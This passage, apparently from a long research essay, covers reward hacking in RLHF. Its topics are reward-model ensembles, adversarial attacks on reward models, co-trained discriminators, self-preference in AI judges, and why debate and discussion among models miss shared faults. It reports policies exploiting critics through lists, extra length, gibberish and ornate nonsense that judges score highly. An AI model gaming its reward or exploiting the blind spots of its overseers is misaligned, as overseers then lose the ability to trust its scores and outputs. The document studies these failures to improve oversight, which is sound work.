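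Ensembles helped but did not solve the problem under reinforcement learning, which takes the policy further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does. With the smallest reward models on the dialogue task, halving the penalty for leaving the starting policy (from 0.05 to 0.025) lowered the T5 evaluator's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single reward model. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 for an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. The decline was larger when PaLM 2 was the evaluator, as one would expect if the T5 evaluator shared the reward models' errors.

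### Habits that every member rewarded

Some habits grew under the ensemble almost exactly as they did under its members. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training, the share was around 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch they shared with the original post, although people had favoured longer summaries and more copying only slightly in the preference data. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since leaving out a figure avoids the risk of getting it wrong.

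Combining scores can't remove an error that all the members share. Write member i's score for an answer y as

r_i(y) = q(y) + c(y) + e_i(y)

where q(y) is the answer's quality, c(y) is the error common to all members, and e_i(y) is the member's own error. The average of five members is q(y) + c(y) plus the average of their own errors. If those are independent, averaging cuts their variance to a fifth, but c(y) stays at full size. The lowest score is

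q(y) + c(y) + min e_i(y)

so c(y) survives there too. If every member adds one point for a list, so do the average and the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores, to penalize answers on which they disagree. The standard deviation depends only on the e_i(y), so a shared error incurs no penalty.

An ensemble can direct more of the policy's training towards errors that its members share. Averaging shrinks the members' individual errors, so the shared ones become the easiest way to raise the score without improving the answer.

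Taking the minimum score can help when only some members share an error. If three members add a point for lists and two add nothing, the average still rises by 0.6, but the minimum may not rise at all. This may apply to the dialogue result, because only three members individually made lists as common as the ensemble did. The published curves for these habits use the average, so they don't show how many lists the minimum would have prevented. In general the minimum did no better than the average, presumably because it also passes on any member's unfairly low score.

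Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles signal uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but poorly for answers far from the training data. On those distant answers, all the members may extend the same slight tendency in the same direction. Training the critic on such answers would supply the missing examples, which adding more seeds would not do.

### Training an attacker to find bad answers

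In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA collected such answers automatically. They trained a language model, the attacker, to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the second one, both rescaled to the same range. If R₁ is above the average for the starting model's answers to the same prompt, the attacker's reward is

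R₁ − λR₂

with λ well above 1. If R₁ is below that average, the attacker gets R₁ minus a large constant. The heavy weight on R₂ matters because two reward models can disagree about a good answer when one finds it good and the other excellent. With equal weights, the attack's success rate on a strict test fell from 93% to 16%.

The researchers kept only answers with a high R₁ and unusually strong disagreement. They paired each with an ordinary answer from the starting model and labelled the ordinary answer as better, so they needed no new human labels. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

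The attack worked very well on unrepaired critics. For three of the best reward models of the time, people agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in 79–100% of cases. Skywork gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron could reward gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B answers without punctuation. Attacks on one of the two Nemotron models did not transfer to the other. This suggests that many such blind spots are specific to one model, although the method also selects for such blind spots, since Llama-Nemotron served as R₂ in the attack on Nemotron 340B.

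A policy kept improving for two to three times as many updates with the repaired reward model as with a conventional one, where it peaked after about 80. The repaired model was also more stable than both ensembles that Bukharin and colleagues tested. In the simulated setting, however, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later. The procedure used three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF, and adding more than about 1,000 attack answers made the results worse, possibly because those answers were too similar to one another.

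The attack data also help explain why penalizing disagreement improved ensembles so little. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 on the attacker's answers but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. Disagreement therefore helps find extreme failures but adds mostly noise elsewhere.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker can miss a bad answer if all the reward models score it highly. For example, the attacker gets little reward for producing excessive lists if R₂ also scores them highly. This kind of adversarial training therefore mainly repairs errors that the critics don't share.

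Two studies from 2026 extend the idea. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found that policies trained with adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the starting model and that an AI judge preferred their answers. The most strongly trained reward model produced these benefits even though it was worse than the ordinary one at predicting preferences on held-out data. Accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore doesn't fully predict how well a reward model will hold up when a policy is trained against it.

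*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to exploit a frozen reward model and a second network, the auditor, to recognize the exploits. The auditor takes the reward model's internal representations as input instead of its score. The auditor's success implies that the reward model represented some difference between exploits and honest answers but did not penalize it enough in the score. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress exploits on others.

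### A discriminator that learns alongside a language model

Chi and colleagues at Microsoft went further and updated the critic throughout training. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a small student model to resemble a teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, using only the teacher's written answers. The critic, or discriminator, starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for a score. For one pass through the data, the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers while the critic learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.

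Adversarial training then repeats the same steps for two more passes. The student writes eight answers to a prompt, the discriminator scores them, and the GRPO algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The discriminator then trains on pairs of the teacher's answer and one of the student's, with the Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models.

The three passes took about 2,400 updates, so roughly 1,600 were adversarial. Chi and colleagues reported no reward hacking in that time, but with the frozen discriminator it began after about 300 updates. BigGAN also collapsed when its discriminator stopped learning, so the pattern holds for both images and text. The two text runs also differed in their earlier training, because the frozen discriminator had first trained for two passes against a single unchanging student.

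The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, finished with a score of 52.1 from GPT-4o on a set of real user requests, compared with 50.6 after imitation alone and 51.7 for the teacher. But its answers differed from the teacher's in length. The table shows the average number of tokens per answer on four sets of prompts.

| Model | LMSYS-Chat | Dolly | Self-Instruct | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
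| Teacher | 329 | 149 | 189 | 379 |
| Student before training | 322 | 202 | 252 | 475 |
| Student after imitation | 319 | 151 | 200 | 403 |
| Student after GAD | 439 | 263 | 284 | 500 |

After adversarial training, the student's answers were 32% to 77% longer than the teacher's on every set. Chi and colleagues explain that GAD preserves the student's original lengths because the student learns from its own answers. This can't explain the result on LMSYS-Chat, where the untrained student already matched the teacher's length and training made its answers longer.

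Length is easy for a discriminator to detect, so the problem is probably that it penalized extra length too little, perhaps because longer answers also had more of the features it associated with the teacher. The choice of model may also explain the length. Among the versions saved during training that gave answers of acceptable length, the researchers picked the one with the highest GPT-4o score, and GPT-4o may favour long answers. Using the discriminator to rescore the student's answers after cutting them to the teacher's usual length would show how much it penalized the extra length.

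Students did worse with a larger discriminator. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's LMSYS-Chat score from 48.9 to 47.8, and a 7-billion-parameter student also did slightly worse with a 14-billion-parameter discriminator. Chi and colleagues conclude that the two networks need to be evenly matched. Skipping the discriminator's initial training did more harm, because its feedback was then too poor for the student to improve much.

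Ma and colleagues at Meta improved on GAD by reusing earlier comparisons to train the discriminator. They drew half of each training batch from a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons and kept the total amount of discriminator training the same. This raised the students' scores from three AI judges by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, averaged over four sets of prompts.

The memory also makes the critic less reactive. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. An optimal discriminator trained only on the current student's answers would score A higher than B by log 16, or 2.77. If recent students gave each answer half the time, mixing in their answers would reduce this gap to about 2.0. The discriminator would still favor A, but the student would be less likely to overshoot.

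In the main configuration, the pool holds examples from only about the last 16 updates, out of 748 in the adversarial phase. It can stop a fault that disappears briefly and returns, but if a fault came back after 100 updates, the pool would no longer contain the old examples of it.

### Would repeated retraining make RLHF behave like a GAN?

Between freezing a reward model and updating it at every step, developers can collect new human comparisons from time to time and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, adding up their gains gives

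k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The improvement over a single round is βd log k. The peak moves k times further out and becomes k times as high, because each round starts a new climb. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as useful as the first and that the policy always has as much left to learn. This can't remain true indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

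After enough rounds of retraining, a reward model resembles a discriminator, which suggests that RLHF should then behave more like a GAN and suffer less from overoptimization. The evidence supports this for bizarre outputs like "pls halp". New comparisons would include the strange summaries, people would reject them, and the next reward model would score them low. In the formula, retraining reduces the damage from β, the part that Gao and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar answers. The contrast between Chi and colleagues' frozen and co-trained discriminators is further evidence that retraining helps.

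But human labels are slow to collect. *CoRe* notes that methods for retraining language reward models rely on new labels or several rounds of training, while its video generator could exploit a fixed critic within a few hundred updates. A GAN's discriminator needs no human labels, because each sample's source determines whether it is real.

If RLHF resembled a GAN, it would also have a GAN's faults, such as missing variety. A discriminator can keep learning and still lack the capacity to detect what the generator leaves out, so this fault has little to do with an outdated critic. Chi and colleagues' simplest experiment shows a related effect in GAD. The teacher's outputs had several peaks, and the student could represent only one. Imitation spread the student's outputs across all the peaks, while adversarial training concentrated them on the part the student could match. Chi and colleagues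 regard this concentration as an advantage for a small student, but it would be a loss wherever variety matters.

A co-trained discriminator also teaches the student the teacher's faults. As Ma and colleagues proved, its optimal score depends on how much likelier an answer is from the teacher than from the student. Suppose the teacher mentions goblins in 10% of its answers and the student in 1%. Other things being equal, the optimal discriminator scores an answer with a goblin higher by

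log(0.10/0.01) − log(0.90/0.99) ≈ 2.4

The student therefore gains by mentioning goblins more often until it reaches 10%. This kind of critic removes differences between the student and the teacher, whether they are faults or improvements.

Retraining on human comparisons avoids copying a teacher, but a habit present in both answers still cancels out of the comparison. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that doesn't depend on comparing two answers. During training, a language model periodically examines a collection of the policy's answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. An AI judge then applies the penalties to every new answer. Because the model that writes the penalties examines many answers together, it may detect a habit that would seem harmless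 in any one of them.

In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually worsened results on outside tests. Habits that the reward model scored highly spread to most answers, and even to the policy's reasoning, which it did not score directly. The penalties suppressed these habits and allowed longer training. They still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits already discovered, which suggests that retraining alone had not been enough. The method still depends on the language model identifying a habit as undesirable, and that model may be biased towards some of the same habits.

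*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends anchoring a co-trained critic to preferences from outside the loop, so that the critic and the policy can't converge on a shared error. This works only if those preferences are sound. Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's labels as correct by design, so their curve excludes any damage from human labelling mistakes. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. If labellers can't tell the difference, their new labels will reward the trick again, and five reward models trained on those labels will all score it highly.

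## Literary nonsense that AI judges rate highly: when the critic shares the writer's taste

Many developers now use a language model, instead of a separate reward model, to score outputs directly. The judge was usually trained on much the same text as the model it scores, and sometimes they are the same model. The two can therefore share a weakness that no human labeller introduced.

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate short texts out of ten for literary quality. He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and repeated the ratings many times. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP story in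 The Star, describes the procedure.

The models consistently rated nonsense higher. One of the most extreme versions began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and scored well. Heilig tested models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. The effect persisted when he switched on their reasoning features, which make a model work through a problem before it answers. Adding nonsense to an argument also raised the models' ratings of it in some cases and lowered them in others.

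### What the ratings establish

The Star gives the direction of the effect but no scores, so it is hard to tell how strong the taste for nonsense is. The result is also hard to interpret because the starting text was three flat sentences, which almost any ornament might improve. A human reader might also give an obscure modernist fragment more credit than something that sounds like a police report. Henry Shevlin, an AI researcher at Cambridge who was not involved, told AFP that it was not clear that humans are so very different.

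The test would be stronger if it also included texts that are just as ornate but make sense. If the models scored the nonsense as highly as those texts, their ratings would depend on ornament and hardly at all on meaning. Human ratings of the same texts would also strengthen the test.

*What is Good?* (2026) gives a different impression of AI taste. It damaged passages by writers such as Virginia Woolf and George Orwell in various ways and had a DeepSeek model rate the results. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the scores only slightly, while damaging the structure lowered them much more. Removing all the literary features at once lowered them by 5.6 points. This suggests that rare words alone shouldn't raise the model's scores much. But DeepSeek may have recognised the famous passages and scored them partly on reputation, and removing good features from good prose is not the same as adding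 bad ones to plain prose.

GPT-5 can also flag the kind of language in Heilig's nonsense. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), researchers asked it to mark one type of fault at a time in a text, and most of its explanations concerned factual errors, jargon and clarity. It may therefore detect that a sentence is unclear but deduct little for it when asked for a single literary score. Asking it for both judgements of the same nonsense would test this.

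A specialised critic didn't fully solve the problem either. The same study compared scores from a reward model trained to measure writing quality with the number of faults that people had marked. The strength of the correlation was 0.48 for news articles and only 0.19 for a set of answers to search questions, so the marked faults accounted for about 23% of the variation in scores for the articles and 4% for the answers.

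### The conjecture that GPT-5 learned to please AI judges

Some readers found GPT-5's own fiction incoherent and suggested that OpenAI had trained the model to write prose that other language models rate highly. Heilig's ratings fit this idea but don't establish it, because they are ratings of texts a person constructed and don't show how GPT-5 got its style. Supporting the idea would take evidence that an AI judge scored fiction during training and that the style became more pronounced as the scores rose. OpenAI could trace the goblins to a reward because it had the training records.

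A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 writes and rewards the same kind of prose because it learned to write and to judge from the same books and reviews. In that case, the two tendencies would appear together even if no judge had ever scored its stories.

Heilig warns that such a taste could pass from one version to the next as companies use models to judge their successors, and says he found signs of this in his tests. The effect persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which is consistent with his explanation but could also be because the models share much of their training data.

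After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. Later models could also have learned the phrases from his publication or online discussion of it. Either way, the old phrases are no longer a fair test, because a model can learn to recognise a few of them without changing its general taste.

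### How a judge comes to share a writer's faults

Suppose that online reviews often praise prose full of rare words and solemn abstractions. A writer trained on those reviews can learn to produce such prose, and a judge trained on them can learn to reward it, without either learning from the other. Sharing a base model links the two more closely, because both lack any distinction that pretraining failed to teach. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed on the best summary much more often when they came from the same pretraining run.

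A judge may also favour text that it finds probable. Write the score that judge J gives an answer y as

q(y) + γ log π_J(y)

where q(y) is the quality of the answer, π_J(y) is the probability that J would write it, and γ is a positive weight. Now let models A and B both judge answers written by A. They agree about quality, so on average A's scores exceed B's by γ times the average of

log[π_A(y)/π_B(y)]

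This average is the KL divergence between the two models, which is positive unless A and B write in exactly the same way. Model A therefore overrates its own answers compared with B, even if it isn't told who wrote them. A close relative of A assigns similar probabilities, so it will overrate them almost as much.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) made this kind of comparison for answers to medical questions. Every judge, including those whose answers rarely came first, ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount. The bias persisted after the researchers controlled for answer order and each judge's generosity, and it was no weaker without a scoring rubric.

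Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, though it might have been expected to increase it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) suggests a possible reason. In that study, 556 people and 13 models compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with versions by GPT-4. Some saw no labels, some saw true ones and some saw false ones. Both people and models favoured passages labelled as human. Labelling an answer as a machine's may therefore lead judges to rate it slightly lower, even when the judge is the model that wrote it.

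The bias also appears when models judge material containing images. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the models it tested favoured their own output to some degree, though GPT-4o did so relatively little. Among models based on Qwen, the judge favoured a related model in 9 of 12 pairings. That is weak evidence on its own, since 12 coin flips give at least nine heads about 7% of the time.

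AI judges may also favour their own text partly because they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model could identify its own text, the more it favoured that text. But a model might simply prefer text it finds probable, which should also be easier for it to recognise, so the correlation could arise without recognition causing the preference. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models to change how well they recognised their own text, and on other properties for comparison. This is better evidence that recognition matters, but it doesn't rule out a separate preference for probable text.

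Neither mechanism explains Heilig's results very well. He assembled the nonsense himself, and few models would be likely to write that exact sequence. A learned association between certain words and literary merit is a better candidate. Measuring the probability that the GPT models assign to each version would test this directly.

### Essays that improved only in the judge's scores

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test in which a writer model repeatedly revised essays to satisfy a judge. The same model played both roles under different instructions. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, the writer model revised it, and the cycle ran five times. They ran the test with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, without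 updating the weights of either.

Twenty-three hired readers with a background in the humanities also scored the essays using the judge's rubric. Three of them scored each version, and nobody scored two versions of the same essay. The readers and GPT-3.5 gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5's scores then rose and levelled off, while the readers' scores fell in the last round. The two kept agreeing only on grammar and punctuation, which improved throughout. The readers found that depth, detail and style either stopped improving after the first revision or got worse towards the end.

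Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. One of their controls shows that this can't be the whole explanation. They gave each essay to another copy of GPT-3.5 that had no record of the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the readers'. Because that copy had the same weights, and therefore the same general tastes, as the judge that inflated its scores, the inflation also required the earlier conversation.

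The researchers then varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge received. When both received the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the readers', and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one received three rounds and the other received one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't fit well with the simplest explanation, that a judge raises its scores when it has a record of the author following its advice, because a judge with three rounds of history has plenty of such evidence whatever the author receives. But each setting had only 23 starting essays, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gap.

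GPT-4 also gave higher scores than the readers did, but the readers' scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. Developers can easily avoid this kind of inflation by having the judge score each draft in a new conversation, but this doesn't help against a taste that the model has in every conversation.

### When a model's own answer really is better

A model that prefers its own answers may be judging fairly, because strong models write better answers than most of their rivals. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated fair preference from bias by using questions with verifiable answers and having every judge evaluate the same set of other models. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of the time those answers were better. Judges still sometimes preferred their own wrong answers, especially on questions they were bad at answering. They did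 this less often when they wrote out long reasoning before the verdict.

Even when a judge prefers its own wrong answer, authorship may have little to do with it. A judge that can't solve a problem often can't tell a correct solution from a faulty one, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measured how often judges chose a wrong answer by another model of similar ability, and subtracted this rate from the apparent self-preference. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the figure from 30.6% to −5.1% for Llama-3.2 3B and from 54.1% to 20.0% for Qwen2.5-72B. Five of the 11 models had no self-preference left. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 7 of the 11 still had a statistically significant one.

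A judge may score a wrong answer highly because it prefers outputs like its own or because it can't solve the problem. A model trained on the judge's scores gets the same undeserved reward either way, but the fixes differ. Switching to a judge from a different model family should reduce self-preference, but if the judge can't solve the problem, its replacement has to be better at the task.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the study found that greater capability didn't reduce judges' self-preference and could make it worse.

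Much professional work has no single correct answer, so people have to set the standard for judging it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own work and graded them by the criteria it applies to employees. The leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those criteria on average. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

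A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A model can therefore outperform other models and still be wrong to prefer its own work to a skilled person's. But Epoch's staff may partly be rewarding house conventions that a model would not be expected to follow, so blind rankings by outside researchers would make the finding more convincing.

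### Measuring how alike two models' errors are

Self-preference is the extreme case of a judge that resembles the writer. Different models can resemble each other too, but raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for accuracy by calculating

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

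The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has k options, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers those where both pick the same wrong option. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions have an expected agreement of 65.3%, so if they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is 0.42. Two models with 95% accuracy have an expected agreement of 90.3%. If they actually agree on 92%, their similarity is only 0.17, although they agree more often than the first pair.

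The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to all the options, so two models that both give a fairly high probability to the same wrong answer count as more alike, even if neither chooses it.

The researchers then had language models judge other models' answers. Google's Gemma 2 27B, for example, judged about 8,700 answers from each of more than 30 models, which ranged from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. Judges tended to give higher scores to models that made errors similar to their own, even after the analysis allowed for how accurate those models were. The favouritism seen within model families therefore extends to similar models from different families.

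*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models using a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked among the wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. On one leaderboard, models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate.

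Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is close to the truth, good models will tend to choose it for good reasons, but it is still counted like any other wrong option. The source of the agreement hardly matters for oversight, since a judge inclined to choose the same wrong answer will approve it.

Suppose a judge answers each question itself and approves any answer that matches its own. If it is wrong 20% of the time, its errors are independent of the writer's, and it picks the writer's wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, it approves about 7% of the writer's wrong answers. If it instead fails on half of the questions the writer gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it approves 30% of them. A more accurate writer makes fewer errors, but if the judge's errors become more like the writer's as both improve, the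 judge will approve a larger share of those that remain.

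## Debate between models: when an opponent exposes a fault and when both sides miss it

A judge whose errors resemble the writer's will approve many of the writer's wrong answers. One proposed remedy is to add a second model and reward it for finding mistakes. Researchers call this debate, but they also use the word for group discussions in which no model is rewarded for finding mistakes.

### Discussion and judged debate

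In a group discussion, several models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. The group's answer is normally the one most of the models end up giving. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025) notes that some researchers call this multi-agent deliberation.

In a judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. In their experiment, two debaters disagreed about which handwritten digit a picture showed, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels from the debaters, and 59.4% with six chosen at random.

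A model that detects a mistake in another model's answer can win a judged debate by pointing it out. In a discussion, it may still mention the mistake, but it loses nothing by agreeing with the group. If developers train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, reinforcement learning makes them more likely to look for such mistakes.

Debate can also make a long argument easier to check. If two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, the judge can ask whether they agree on the result after step 512, then continue with the half that contains their first disagreement. After ten halvings, the judge only has to check one step.

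### Four conditions for exposing a fault

A fault makes a debater lose only if the opponent notices it and can explain it, the judge accepts the explanation, and the fault hurts one side more than the other. Many faults can go unpenalized even when each step usually succeeds. If an opponent notices 80% of faults, can explain 80% of those, and convinces the judge in 80% of the remaining cases, at most 51% of faults are penalized.

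For debate to expose a fault, the fault must hurt one side more than the other. Suppose two models debate whether a medical trial found a large benefit or a small one, and both rely on a table with the treatment and control groups swapped. A debater that noticed the swap would gain nothing by mentioning it, because the correction would ruin both cases.

A fault that both debaters share cancels out when the judge compares them, just as a verbal habit in both answers cancels out in reward-model training. Debaters usually also have a word limit, so pointing out a shared fault leaves them fewer words for points that could win.

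Giving the two models different tasks avoids the cancellation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge gives a verdict. The critic has no solution of its own to defend, so every fault it finds counts in its favour. But if the critic is closely related to the model that wrote the solution, it may still miss faults.

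### Two critics that miss the same faults

Let each of two critics miss a fault with probability m, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both critics always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The first term is the probability under independence, and the second is the covariance of the two misses. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0, 4% of faults get past both critics. With ρ = 0.8, 17% do, only slightly fewer than the 20% that get past one critic alone.

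Dividing by m gives the chance that the second critic misses a fault the first has missed, m + ρ(1 − m). This chance is 20% for independent critics and 84% when ρ is 0.8, so the second critic's catch rate on those faults falls from 80% to 16%. The same calculation applies if the first critic is the writer checking its own draft, since only the faults it misses reach the opponent.

Lowering the correlation between the critics' misses can help about as much as improving the critics. Starting from a miss rate of m = 0.2 and a correlation of ρ = 0.8, halving each critic's miss rate reduces the share of faults that both miss to 8.2%. Keeping the miss rate and lowering ρ to 0.3 reduces it to 8.8%. A second critic that misses 40% of faults can also be a better choice if its misses are independent of the first critic's, because both then miss only 8%.

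Real critics are rarely independent. Different language models often choose the same wrong answer, and image detectors with one architecture missed much of what a different architecture caught. Some faults are also hard to find, so even critics with nothing else in common tend to miss the same ones.

### Discussions that spread a misconception

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), built a mathematical model of how a shared misconception spreads through a discussion. In their framework, a language model assigns weights to several interpretations of a question. For each answer it reads, it multiplies each interpretation's weight by how well the answer fits that interpretation.

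For example, a model might initially think the right interpretation is four times as likely as a wrong one, then read three answers that each fit the wrong one twice as well. The odds become 4 × ½ × ½ × ½ = ½, so the model now favours the wrong interpretation. This would be reasonable if the answers were independent evidence. But three copies of one model with the same misconception provide something closer to a single piece of evidence, and a single piece would have left the odds at two to one in favour of the right interpretation.

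Estornell and Liu proved that, in their theoretical model, the group's expected accuracy falls as more members share the misconception. To test how far real models follow a majority, they also showed each model eleven answers and varied how many gave a particular, randomly chosen reply. The more often the reply appeared, the more likely the model was to repeat it.

Discussion still usually helped. Discussion among six copies of one model beat a single copy in 15 of 16 comparisons, mostly by five points or less. But a single copy is a weak baseline, because a simple vote among six separate answers might have done as well.

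The researchers then tried passing on only the most varied and relevant answers and having a model refute misconceptions before the next round. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, one copy of GPT-3.5 was 61% accurate. Six copies were 63% accurate after ordinary discussion and 69% accurate with these changes.

### More agreement, including on wrong answers

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared discussion against both a vote and extra thinking time. They tested three models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters, using three copies of one model at a time. In the control condition, each copy had the same number of turns to reconsider its answer but never received the others' answers.

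On questions with fixed options, three rounds of discussion improved accuracy by 1.2 percentage points over a vote on the initial answers for two of the models. The third model's gain of 0.5 points was within the margin of error. But all three copies of a model agreed on a wrong answer more often than in the control condition, by 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 points for the three models. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time.

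Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent opinions three agreeing copies are worth. If ρ is the correlation between whether one copy is right and whether another is, the number is

3/(1 + 2ρ)

The formula gives 3 independent opinions when the copies err independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions where the copies had at first disagreed, discussion left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 independent opinions, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after separate reflection. These figures correspond to correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 after discussion and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection. So even critics that start with different blind spots can end up making the same errors once they have read each other's verdicts.

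The copies often changed their answers before working through the arguments in writing. The researchers interrupted one model, Qwen3.5-9B, just after it had read the other answers and made it choose immediately. When it later changed its answer, it had already chosen the new one at that point 65% of the time, compared with 22% in the control condition.

Two other studies found much the same. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) compared the majority's answers to 200 questions before and after discussion. Discussion corrected 5 of the 48 answers that were initially wrong and overturned 6 of the 152 that were right, a net loss of one correct answer.

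In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round. An extra vote to verify the answer corrected some errors when held before the discussion but none when held afterwards. Disagreement is often the only sign that an answer needs checking, so it makes sense to record each model's verdict before the models read each other's.

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran several discussion methods on 13 datasets, sampled 100 cases with wrong final answers, and classified the causes by hand. In 65 of them, the models had reinforced each other's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, a right answer came up during the discussion but the final selection step didn't choose it. These counts don't show that discussion caused the failures, because if all the models began with the same wrong answer, a vote would have failed too.

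### Mixing different models

In Li and colleagues' tests, groups of different models usually did better than the worst single-model group but worse than the best, even though mixing should help if copies of one model share too many errors. Across three methods and two kinds of dataset, the mixed group beat the best single-model group once, tied once and lost four times. Mixing may still be useful when nobody knows which model is best for a task, since the mixed group often came close to the best single-model group.

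*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested discussion among AI judges. Three small models, given a reference answer, each judged whether a student's answer was correct. They then criticised each other's verdicts for up to five rounds. The best mixed group reached 84.52% accuracy, while its strongest member, Qwen3-4B, reached 87.81% alone.

The researchers suggest that the weaker models swayed the stronger one, but they measured such swaying only among three copies of Qwen3-4B. When those copies disagreed at first, the correct one gave in to wrong arguments in 35–40% of cases.

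The mixed-group result is weak evidence about diversity. The best group was not very diverse, since all three members were Qwen models, and one of them reached only 76.89% alone. The group's score after discussion was slightly above its members' average of about 83.6%. A group that included a Llama model also scored about two points below its strongest member. A vote among the same three models without discussion would separate the effect of discussion from the effect of adding weaker judges.

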